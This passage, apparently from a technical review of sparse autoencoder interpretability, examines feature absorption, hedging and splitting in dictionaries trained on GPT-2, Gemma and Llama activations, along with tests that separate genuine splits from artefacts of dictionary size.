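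By a criterion closer to the original metric, TopK dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40 had average absorption rates of 22% to 32%. No TopK dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. This fits the calculation for the twelve-feature toy model, where the pressure to absorb should ease once the limit on active latents is high enough.

Absorption rates for ReLU dictionaries were at most 7.8%, but a rate can be low because the dictionary never learned a general latent that could be absorbed. In ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's words, and no other latent took over the words they missed.

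The general latent can also be inactive for a different reason than in the toy model. In the toy model, the encoder subtracts the child feature until the parent's latent reaches zero. In the TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 20, the general latent's score was still positive on 85% to 96% of the words where only a narrower latent fired, but it was inactive because other latents had higher scores. It usually ranked far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 at an L0 of 80 or more. The four-feature toy model correctly predicts the gap but doesn't include the competition between thousands of latents.

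### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary may have fewer gaps than a wide one, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that it has a different problem. When a dictionary is too narrow to represent correlated features separately, it mixes them into one latent, which is called *feature hedging*.

Their simplest example uses the same frequencies as the derivation above, with the parent alone on 20% of inputs and both features on 5%, but gives the autoencoder only one latent. If that latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. If it tilts slightly towards the child, the reconstruction gets a little worse when the parent is alone and much better when both are present. Ignoring bias terms and the L1 penalty, the best direction has about 0.24 units of the child per unit of the parent,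 which reduces the error to 0.038. In the trained latent, the ratio of child to parent was about a quarter.

Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. A stronger penalty doesn't remove hedging in this example, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as a correct one. If the two features are only positively correlated, so that the child sometimes occurs alone, a strong enough penalty can remove the hedging. If they are negatively correlated, the latent acquires a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

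The researchers looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing its training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new ones. The score is the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions. They measured the decoder because, in the toy model, absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder unchanged.

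The tested dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never fell to zero. Its decline with width agrees with the toy model, but interpreting a shift in direction as hedging also depends on the toy model. In a language model, nobody can check whether the 64 new latents match true features, so some of the shift could have another cause.

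### Too few active latents

A dictionary can also hedge when it has enough latents but too few are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features, but with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each acquired a component of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution.

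A larger toy model had 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 active. The autoencoder recovered them exactly with an L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The mixed dictionary still had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 of 5 (4.88). So when L0 is too low, lower reconstruction error can indicate worse latents.

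To find the right L0 without knowing the features, the researchers measured how strongly latents that should be inactive overlap with a typical activation. Mixed latents overlap more because they contain pieces of many features. In the toy model, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way was also the one at which small groups of latents worked best as classifiers.

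Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low. The match with classification performance supports this, but performance on chosen categories isn't a direct check on the language model's features. The conclusion also depends on language models resembling the toy model closely enough for the measure of overlap to identify the right L0.

### Why no dictionary size is neutral

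In the toy models, researchers know the correct dictionary size and can test an autoencoder of that size. When two features are hierarchical, an autoencoder with one latent hedges, while one with two latents absorbs. In the four-feature experiment, the autoencoder also had exactly as many latents as features, and the general latent still had a gap. Adding more latents wouldn't remove the incentive to absorb, because firing one latent instead of two would still be sparser.

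A language-model dictionary can have absorption and hedging at once. It may contain a latent for "short" that absorbs a spelling feature, and also lack a latent for a rarer feature, which it mixes into other latents. This combination may help explain why a fix that worked in a toy model failed in a language model. Making the encoder and decoder share weights eliminated absorption in the toy, but dictionaries trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to have it. According to *Broken Latents*, sharing weights also fails in toys with fewer latents than features. The first toy did not have this shortage of latents, but every language-model dictionary probably does.

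Researchers who study splitting by comparing dictionaries of two widths therefore can't treat either one as correct. As the dictionary grows, a latent may lose a feature that it had wrongly mixed in, and it may also develop a new gap. Both changes make the latent more specific, but losing the feature makes it more accurate and developing the gap makes it less accurate.

Absorption depends on L0 as well as width, as the sharp drop in absorption at a higher L0 shows. But no value of L0 is obviously safe. Lowering it encourages both absorption and hedging, while raising it too far produces latents that cover several unrelated categories.

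### Whether "starts with S" is the model's category

These absorption rates depend on a category that a person chose. The researchers trained the probe to recognise words that start with S, and the direction it learned may predict the label without being a single feature of the model.

Suppose the model had a separate feature for each word, and the features for words with the same first letter had slightly similar directions. A probe could use what those directions share to classify words by first letter, but the model would have no general first-letter feature for the "short" latent to absorb. That latent would describe the model correctly, and the gap would exist only relative to the person's category.

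The 36-dictionary study somewhat supports this objection. The most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of a letter's words matched that letter well in only 5% of cases. Most of the others covered something closer to "this letter appears near the start". The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

The absorbing latents weren't simple subcategories of the letter either, since about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with it. Many represented a word or stem, often with translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each absorbing latent accounted for about 1% of the general latent's misses. According to the study, absorption can arise from overlapping categories as well as from a strict hierarchy. The toy version with a child that sometimes occurs alone is closer to this overlap, but the child was alone in only 5% of its occurrences.

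The same study measured absorption without the probe's direction, by counting words on which a narrower latent fired but none of the letter's main latents did. Across the TopK dictionaries, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. The correlation rose to 0.993 when the researchers also chose the main latents without the probe. So the results don't depend on details of the probe, though they still depend on the letter labels, which is the more serious part of the objection.

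Absorption also isn't limited to spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to ten families of concepts in GPT-2, each with 4 to 16 members. At an L0 of 120, the best ordinary dictionaries averaged 46.4% on the absorption score and 25.0% on a stricter score for complete gaps. But people chose these families too, and the researchers trained a probe for each one.

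The best reply to the objection is the experiment on "short". Removing the probe's direction from that latent eliminated its effect on the answer, so the model uses that direction when it spells the word. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy. But because the prompt asked for a first letter, the experiment doesn't show that the model treats "starts with S" as one category in ordinary text.

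The case against using these latents as detectors is therefore stronger than the case that they misrepresent the model. Anyone who uses the "starts with S" latent to find words that start with S will miss some, whatever the model's own categories are. A latent that seemed to detect deception would likewise miss some cases. Researchers have to test separately whether a given gap hides a feature of the model.

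### What carried over from the toy

The toy model's account of absorption carried over because it needs only three conditions, all of which language models plausibly meet: some features nearly always imply others, the dictionary has latents for both the general and the specific feature, and its training rewards or requires sparsity. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on how the network produced its activations. By contrast, the result of the sphere calculation changed completely when the number of dimensions went from three to hundreds.

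The three-neuron digit network meets only some of these conditions. It has a possible hierarchy, because every slanted seven is a seven. But the one-latent limit that forces its autoencoder to combine digit and slant would also force a gap in the general "seven" latent, so the gap wouldn't show that training favours absorption over an available alternative.

Allowing two active latents would restore the choice, but three dimensions would still be too few to study it well. A slant feature would probably overlap with several digits, and subtracting it from one latent could disturb others. The experimenters also wouldn't know which directions the network uses for sevens and for slant. Chanin and colleagues could tell that sparsity had caused the gap in their toy model because they knew every direction and the autoencoder could have represented each feature separately.

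## Continuous structure and noise cut into pieces

Splitting can also occur when activations spread over a region, a curve or a surface, because extra latents can cover the spread more closely even if the network has no finer features, frequent combinations or hierarchies. Of the causes of splitting, this is the most similar to what happens in the three-neuron digit network, where extra latents can always divide the sphere further.

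### Two round clouds

The toy model in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* has only two groups of activations. Each activation starts at one of two opposite points in 100 dimensions, both two units from the origin. Random noise of similar size in every direction then shifts it. The groups overlap so little that a single flat boundary sorts more than 95% of activations correctly.

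The ideal dictionary would seem to have two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cloud. An autoencoder with only two latents learns roughly this solution when the L1 penalty is between 1 and 3. The researchers compared the best two-latent dictionary of this kind with one of 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution as the data. They tuned the scale of the random dictionary's encoder but didn't train it. The random dictionary still had a lower total loss at every penalty they tried, up to about 7, where the two ideal latents hardly ever fire. The claim that this holds for any L1 penalty is therefore based on tests over a fine grid of values, not a proof.

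The random dictionary does better because most of the loss comes from the noise. An activation's squared length averages 104, of which the noise contributes 100 and the centre of the cloud only 4. The two ideal latents lie on one line, so they can remove only the squared error along that line, which averages 5. A single random direction usually does worse, but the dictionary has 1,000 of them, and only one has to fit the current activation. A typical activation extends a little over 3 units along the best of them, so that latent can remove about 10 units of squared error, twice as much as an ideal one.

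A stronger penalty doesn't reverse this. If an activation extends p units along a latent, the latent can lower the loss by at most (p − α/2)² at penalty α, provided that p is greater than α/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from p for every latent, so the latent with the larger p stays ahead. At α = 3, an ideal latent gains about 1 on average and the best random latent about 3. (These figures assume that the encoder always picks the best latent, which a ReLU encoder can only approximate with a threshold.)

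More data doesn't help either, because the researchers never fitted the random directions to a sample. A new activation from the same clouds is just as likely to have a good match. The wide autoencoders they trained on this data also ended up with many active latents.

In the earlier calculation for featureless data, extra directions seemed to help little in high dimensions. Here the best of 1,000 directions explains only about a tenth of the squared length, but that is still more than the two-cloud structure explains. The incentive to split therefore depends on the size of the spread around a feature relative to the feature itself. In a language model that spread is hard to interpret, because what looks like noise around one feature may be other features.

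### A two-valued attribute in GPT-2

The researchers built this toy model to explain the splitting they had seen in GPT-2 Small. They were studying sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". One attention head in a late layer helps copy the right name. Its query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, carries information about both names and whether the correct one came first or second.

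The dictionaries that split this order into ten or more latents had been trained on exactly this kind of sentence. Two directions, one for each order, would have been enough to account for the model's behaviour. The researchers calculated each one by averaging the activations of sentences with that order. According to the preprint of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, swapping such vectors changed GPT-2's predictions as intended in more than 80% of cases, across all the attributes and groups of heads tested. The model uses the order of the names, but nobody has found a use for the ten or more latents. This is probably the best example of an artefact of dictionary size in a language model.

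The extra latents appeared even though the dictionary still had other features to represent. The same query also carries the repeated name ("John" in the example), and removing that information changes the model's preference for the correct name. Yet in a search over many training settings, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, the researchers never found good latents for more than 22 of the 216 names in that role. They attribute this mainly to the vectors for the other name being slightly longer. When they shrank those vectors, latents for more of the repeated names appeared. So splitting may not have caused the missing latents, but a dictionary can split a two-valued attribute before it has covered other information that the model uses.

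The two-cloud toy model reproduces the splitting but not the agreement between training runs. In a round cloud no direction is special, so where one run splits the cloud shouldn't match where another does. The GPT-2 latents agreed across retrainings more than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the only cause of the splitting. The spread around each order must have some structure, and the names are an obvious candidate for its source, since they vary within each order. If so, some of the pieces may be unrecognised combinations of the order and a group of names.

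### How curved features compete for latents

Some properties vary by degree, such as temperature, or in a cycle, such as the time of day. A network can represent such a property as a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examines how a growing dictionary should divide its latents between manifolds and ordinary features that have a single direction.

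The model makes two simplifying assumptions: every latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. (Composition and absorption both violate the first.) The total loss is then a sum over features:

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss on that feature. For a feature that is either on or off, the first latent removes all the reconstruction error, so a second doesn't help. If every feature were like this, growing the dictionary would add features from most to least frequent.

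An autoencoder can keep assigning new latents to a single manifold. In one experiment, ReLU autoencoders trained on points around a circle kept reducing their loss by giving each latent a shorter arc, until the loss levelled off at dozens of latents.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+r), and the loss on a common manifold falls as n^−t as it receives n latents. The next ordinary feature is then worth about i^−(1+r), and the next latent on the manifold about n^−(1+t). An optimal dictionary keeps these two values roughly equal, so the number of features it finds grows as

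features found ∝ n^((1+t)/(1+r))

If t is smaller than r, the exponent is below one and the manifold takes a larger share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With r = 0.5 and t = 0.05, ten times as many latents would represent only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

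Whether real manifolds behave like this depends on their shape. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, autoencoders used at least 10,000 latents without the loss levelling off, and t was about 0.05. But when the activations also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

The likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires when an activation extends far enough along its direction, so a fixed threshold can't define a narrow patch when activation lengths vary. If every activation has length 1, a threshold of 0.9 restricts a latent to activations within 26 degrees of its direction. An activation of length 2 would pass the same threshold from up to 63 degrees away, while one of length 0.5 would fail even if it pointed exactly along the latent's direction.

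This complicates the argument from the three-neuron network, whose first premise is that the toy dictionary splits as it grows. The digit network's activations almost certainly vary in length. If they filled a thick shell around the origin, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty might stop at about six latents. A TopK autoencoder might continue, because it compares latents, and lengthening an activation doesn't change which latent scores highest (ignoring biases). The experiments covered ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which both use thresholds, but not TopK.

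The evidence from real dictionaries is indirect. To estimate r, the researchers sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an r of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own formula is −(1+r), so these slopes would make r negative and don't support the estimate. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, places r between 0.07 and 0.34. That range is above the t of 0.05 for hollow spheres, but the difference matters little if real manifolds vary in length and stop absorbing latents early. The researchers consider this possibility the best argument against the problem and leave the question open.

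They also looked for crowding. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one the researchers examined closely, all of those neighbours had stopped firing. This makes massive crowding unlikely in these dictionaries but doesn't rule out modest splitting, since a circle would need about 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours reached a cosine similarity of 0.97.

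### Three ways to cover a curved shape

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined what the latents assigned to a manifold do. They built synthetic 128-dimensional activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once, and found three patterns in the latents' behavior.

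| Pattern | Latents used for one shape | Which of them fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the shape's dimensions | All of them, at every point |
| Shattering | Many | Almost none, because each covers its own patch |
| Dilution | Many | Those that cover the same region, in overlapping groups |

In capture, the latents work like the axes of a graph, and their activity gives a point's coordinates. In shattering, as in the sphere calculation, each activation has one latent. In dilution, several latents cover each region, and the active group changes gradually along the shape.

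Every dictionary in this experiment had the same width, so the changes between patterns came from the number of active latents. Shattering appeared when few latents could be active, capture when an intermediate number could, and dilution when many could. The range for capture is uncertain. By one measure, capture was best with about 4 active latents, but the groups of latents that belonged to each shape were clearest with 8 to 16. The higher range is more plausible, because a circle needs at least two latents and a doughnut four, so four shapes usually need about ten.

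Bhalla and colleagues then studied dictionaries of 32,768 and 65,536 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts about temperatures, ages, years, colours and other graded concepts. They found dilution, in which reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, and individual latents responded to overlapping regions. Some latents fired on years with the same final digit, while others followed the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's summary describes a latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

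It is unclear whether such latents are genuine or artefacts. When the researchers moved Llama's activations along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed in a predictable order. The model therefore uses the difference between cold and hot, and latents for the two ends match that difference. But nothing suggests that the model has a boundary between one latent and the next. The dictionary's training determines where the boundaries fall and how many pieces the curve is cut into.

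### Seven days or one circle

Days of the week are a harder case because they have both separate names and a cyclical order. In an informal comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents had a single latent for days of the week, while one with 49,152 had latents for individual days and some that fired on several days. The direction of the smaller dictionary's latent was close to the average of the single-day directions.

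This could be a clear case of genuine splitting, with one category replaced by its seven members, or the seven latents could be pieces of a single circular feature. The second reading is possible because Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's activations for the days lie around a circle, as earlier work had found in other language models.

The geometry is similar to that of the three-neuron toy model. If the seven day directions were evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, they would average to zero, so they must also share a component. The simplest arrangement has three dimensions, one for "day of the week" and two for the circle. If the shared and circular parts are equally strong, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.81, while Monday and Thursday have a similarity of 0.05. Each day has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent.

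A dictionary could capture this shape with four latents, one for the shared part and three for the plane of the circle, which needs three because latents can't have negative activity. Two or three of these latents would be active for each day. If the dictionary instead had a separate latent for each of the seven days, it would need three more entries, but only one latent would be active at a time. Training a wide, sparse dictionary therefore favors the seven latents whether the model has seven features or one circle, so finding them doesn't show which the model has.

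Co-activation gives more information. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is on or off, and fit a model that assigns a coupling to every pair. The coupling is positive if the two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each fires and for the other latents. They score a group of latents by averaging the signs of its couplings. A score near +1 indicates capture, a score near −1 indicates shattering, and a score in between indicates dilution.

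Seven day latents form 21 pairs. If no two ever fire together, the score is −1, which rules out capture. But seven separate features would give the same score, because a word that means Monday doesn't also mean Thursday. If each latent also fired weakly on the days just before and after its own, seven pairs would have positive couplings and fourteen would have negative ones, for a score of about −0.33. That pattern would be evidence for a circle, since there would be no reason for unrelated features to overlap in calendar order. Researchers would have to measure the overlap on text that mentions only one day, because phrases such as "Saturday and Sunday" could also make neighbours fire together.

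Splitting also depends on whether any activations lie between the days. Bhalla and colleagues' prompts combined a day with a time, so late Monday evening might lie partway towards Tuesday. If activations fill the whole circle, splitting should continue past seven latents. A circle is one-dimensional, so by the earlier formula, doubling the latents to fourteen would cut the remaining error to about a quarter. If the activations occupy only seven points, seven latents remove that error completely and leave nothing to split.

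Steering experiments can't easily settle this. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. But they created the intermediate activations themselves, and a network's output changes gradually between almost any two activations. Evidence that the model produces such intermediate activations on ordinary text would be more convincing.

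The two descriptions may also both be correct. A model could store the seven days of the week on one circle, using their identity to predict what happens on Mondays and their order to work out what comes two days later. Splitting the days into seven latents would then reflect real distinctions, but no single latent would show the order. Comparing the latents' directions might not reveal the order either. In a small test on colours, days and temperature, grouping latents by co-activation correctly put each concept's latents together, but grouping them by the cosine similarity of their directions did not. Methods that look for split families by direction alone could therefore miss this kind of family.

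### Where a low-dimensional toy could be a fair guide

Days, temperatures, ages and years are good candidates for the low-dimensional patches where the three-neuron arithmetic could apply. For such concepts, the toy model correctly suggests that latents can divide a continuous range into easily named regions, and that the number of regions may depend on the dictionary's width.

Small components are another candidate. The query of one attention head in GPT-2 Small has 64 dimensions, while the main activations have 768. By the earlier formula for featureless data, the best of 1,024 directions would explain about 22% of the variance in 64 dimensions and 2% in 768. This difference may help explain why the clearest meaningless split in a language model comes from an attention head.

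Even in these places, the toy model can mispredict the form that splitting takes. If its autoencoder is limited to one latent per image, it can produce shattering but not the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. The toy model also has no other, rare features competing for latents, so it can't show when a language model's dictionary would stop dividing a curve and represent a new feature instead.

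The toy model is probably a poor guide to how broad categories such as mathematical text split. Such a split could come from dozens of finer features or from combinations with other topics, and three dimensions are too few for either.

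## Tests that separate genuine splitting from artefacts

Different causes of splitting can produce latents that look the same, so researchers need measurements for which the explanations predict different results. Below, the parent is the broad latent in the smaller dictionary, and the children are the more specific latents that replace it in the larger one.

### Retraining with a new random seed

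The random seed sets a sparse autoencoder's initial weights. Dictionaries trained from different seeds should contain the same children if those children match features of the network, but if the children only divide up a round cloud of noise, the divisions should fall in different places for each seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. The dictionaries received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable share fell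 with more training but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The researchers then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is good evidence that most stable latents depend on something GPT-2 learned, not only on regularities in the text.

The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings much more often. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other dictionaries, but as a group they spanned much the same part of activation space in every dictionary, so they weren't simply noise. This is expected if the network uses a region of activation space and each training run produces different directions within it. The shared region's effective dimension was about 0.6 times that of the whole layer, or over 450, so it is not one small patch like the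 surface of the three-neuron sphere. It could still consist of many small patches.

A synthetic experiment shows that real features can also fail this test. The researchers built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 returned almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. A child that doesn't return may therefore match nothing in the network, or it may belong to a group of features that the dictionary can't separate.

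Artefacts can be stable too, so stability can mislead. In the toy models of absorption, the gap in the general latent lowers the training loss whatever the starting weights, so it should return with every seed. The same is true of a latent for a very frequent combination. The 96 dictionaries also shared their training data, so an accident of that data could appear in all of them.

A threshold of 0.7 is also too loose for split latents. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so if four or more evenly spaced latents cover a circle in each dictionary, every latent will have a match in the next dictionary, however far the latents have rotated. In the earlier example of weekdays on a circle, each day's latent had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent. By this test, a dictionary with only the general latent would seem to contain all seven days. A study of splitting would need a stricter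 threshold and a one-to-one match between children, and should check that matched children fire on the same inputs.

Stability also depends on the number of active latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80 per token, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents. A comparison of stability at two widths should therefore use the same design and number of active latents at both.

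### Dictionaries that stay near random directions

Since a clear label doesn't show that a latent matches a feature, any argument from children that are easy to name needs a control.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such controls for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the first, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed. In the second, they start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder is random and stays fixed. The rest of the autoencoder trains normally in all three.

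The table compares the 0.8 control with ordinary training.

| Measure | Directions kept near random | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of classifiers that use few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

To test the descriptions, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The editing test swaps latents, such as those for two cities, and checks whether only the intended fact changes, much like the earlier GPT-2 experiment with Tokyo and Paris.

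These directions can learn more than Shi and colleagues suggest when they describe them as barely moving from their random initialisation. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn which inputs should activate each latent.

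The dictionaries with completely fixed directions are a stricter control. They explained only 58% of the variance, and their editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinarily trained dictionaries. But in one setting, classifiers that used a single latent were 70% accurate with either kind of dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given category by luck.

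Clear labels for "algebra" and "geometry" are weak evidence that the network has those two features, and so is a classifier that works well with one child latent. Both results should be judged by how much better the trained dictionary does than the control, and on readability the difference is small.

To apply this control to splitting, one could train two near-random dictionaries of different widths and search them for parents and children. The search would have to use firing patterns, because a search by direction would find almost no families. If two latents start in unrelated directions and both learn the same new direction, the 0.8 rule limits their cosine similarity to about 0.36. If a search by firing pattern found nearly as many families as in normally trained dictionaries, nested firing would be weak evidence about the network's features.

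The random-weight GPT-2 shows what a dictionary finds in a network that has learned nothing, whereas the near-random dictionary shows how much a score depends on learned directions. Latents from the random-weight network could also get high scores for their descriptions, which is another reason not to rely on readability.

### Matching a parent to its children

To run any of these tests, researchers must know which latents are the children of which parent. Suvorikova and colleagues match whole dictionaries at once instead of pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour. They use optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one set of places to another.

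Here the quantity is a latent's total squared activity, as a share of its dictionary's total. Moving some of it from latent j to latent k costs

cost = 2(1 − ρ)

per unit, where ρ is the co-activation score from the earlier example of an ideal split. The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire in proportion and 2 if they never fire together. The method must move all of the first dictionary's activity and give each latent in the second exactly its own share.

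In the ideal split, 36% of the mathematics latent's activity goes to the algebra latent and 64% to the geometry latent. Absorption produces a different pattern. In the earlier example, a general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with a specific feature on another 5%. Suppose the first dictionary has a correct latent for each feature, but the second dictionary's general latent doesn't fire when the specific feature is present. Then 80% of the correct general latent's activity goes to its successor and 20% to the absorbing latent, while all of the specific latent's activity goes to the absorbing latent.

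A similar calculation for composition gives a third pattern. If features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and together on 5%, the latent for the combination takes over half the activity of A's latent and half the activity of B's. By contrast, an absorbing latent takes over part of one latent's activity and all of the other's.

Hedging can look like a split because two cleaner latents take over the activity of one mixed latent. We can tell hedging from a split by checking whether the new latents ever fire together, since the children of an ideal split never do.

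These clean patterns come from small, isolated groups of latents. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents compete for the same activity, and the researchers' version of the method spreads activity slightly to stabilise the calculation.

One test compares dictionaries of the same width trained from different seeds. In one pair, trained on a tiny language model for children's stories, each dictionary has a latent that responds to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of the first latent's activity is matched to the second, but this makes up only about 55% of the second's activity. The first latent looks like a child of the second, although the dictionaries are the same width. Researchers should therefore count how many such pairs appear between dictionaries of equal size before attributing them to dictionary size.

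Even a perfect match can't show that a split is genuine. The mathematics latent's activity would split in the same 36-to-64 ratio whether the network distinguished algebra from geometry or the dictionary had divided the texts arbitrarily.

### Editing each child separately

The most direct test of genuine splitting is to edit the activation along each child feature's direction and compare the outputs. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, and claims near the top require this kind of intervention.

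A fair comparison would add the same amount of each child's direction to the same activation and record how the next-token probabilities change. If the model has separate features for algebra and geometry, one direction might make "polynomial" more likely and the other "triangle". If the split is arbitrary, the two changes should be nearly the same.

Testing whether two child features have nearly the same effect on the model's output requires a baseline. Two unit-length child directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 still differ by a vector of length 0.63, and almost any difference of that size will change the output a little. Researchers could compare the children with pairs of random directions that have the same angles to the parent and to each other. The children's effects would count as evidence that the model uses the distinction only if they differed more, or more systematically,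 than those of the random pairs.

If the latent for "the" in machine-learning text is only a composition of "the" and machine learning, removing those two directions from it should leave nothing that affects the output. If what remains still changes the output consistently, the model probably has a feature for the combination as well. With absorption, removing the parent's direction from the child should eliminate the part of the child's effect that comes from the parent, as it did for the spelling component of the "short" latent. If the children lie along a manifold, the effect should change gradually from one child to the next.

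The choice of similarity measure can determine a test's result in advance. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity between latents by removing each latent's contribution from the same inputs and comparing the changes in output. Removing a latent changes nothing on inputs where it is inactive, so two children that never fire together have a causal similarity of exactly zero, even if they have the same effect when they fire. By this measure, an arbitrary split would look like two features with unrelated effects. Adding each child's direction to the same activation and comparing the effects avoids the problem.

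If the children share exactly the same direction, as in the ideal split, they have the same effect in the addition test. This result is correct for the latents, because a later layer can't distinguish algebra from geometry using a direction they share. The model may still represent the difference elsewhere.

The existing evidence is mostly about latents in general, rather than split children. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either some stable latents or four times as many unstable ones from GPT-2's reconstructed activations. Stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so removing four times as many unstable latents more than made up for their lower firing rate. Removing the stable latents still harmed next-token prediction much more. If many split children are unstable, this suggests that each matters little, but it doesn't show whether their effects differ.

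The editing scores for near-random dictionaries are another reason for caution. In that test, a trained mask chooses which latents to swap, and a group of latents can jointly carry an attribute even if none of them matches it individually. A successful group edit is therefore poor evidence about individual children. To test for splitting, researchers should edit one child at a time and run the same edits in a control dictionary.

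A small effect may mean that several children each produce part of the total effect, or that the model uses the distinction only in certain contexts. A negative result on a few prompts is therefore weaker evidence than a clear positive one.

### Training with a different objective

A split that exists only because the ordinary training objective rewards it might disappear under a different objective. Researchers have tried objectives that favour general latents or penalise similar ones.

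*Matryoshka* autoencoders arrange their latents in nested groups. The smallest group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and so must each larger group. The smallest group doesn't have room for a separate latent for every kind of punctuation mark, so training favours a general punctuation latent there, which is hard to remove later.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises pairs of similar latents, more strongly the closer their directions are. The penalty takes the square root of each latent's total squared activity over a batch of inputs and adds the two results. If one latent fires at strength one on 100 inputs and the other stays silent, the sum is 10. If the two latents divide those inputs equally, each contributes about 7.1, and the sum rises to about 14.1. An ordinary L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, so it doesn't discourage the split.

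Jin and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents with about 100 active per token and five random seeds. The baseline is BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch. OrtSAE is the earlier penalty on latents that aren't perpendicular.

| Training method | Absorption score | Latents per first letter | Average cosine to most similar latent |
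|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

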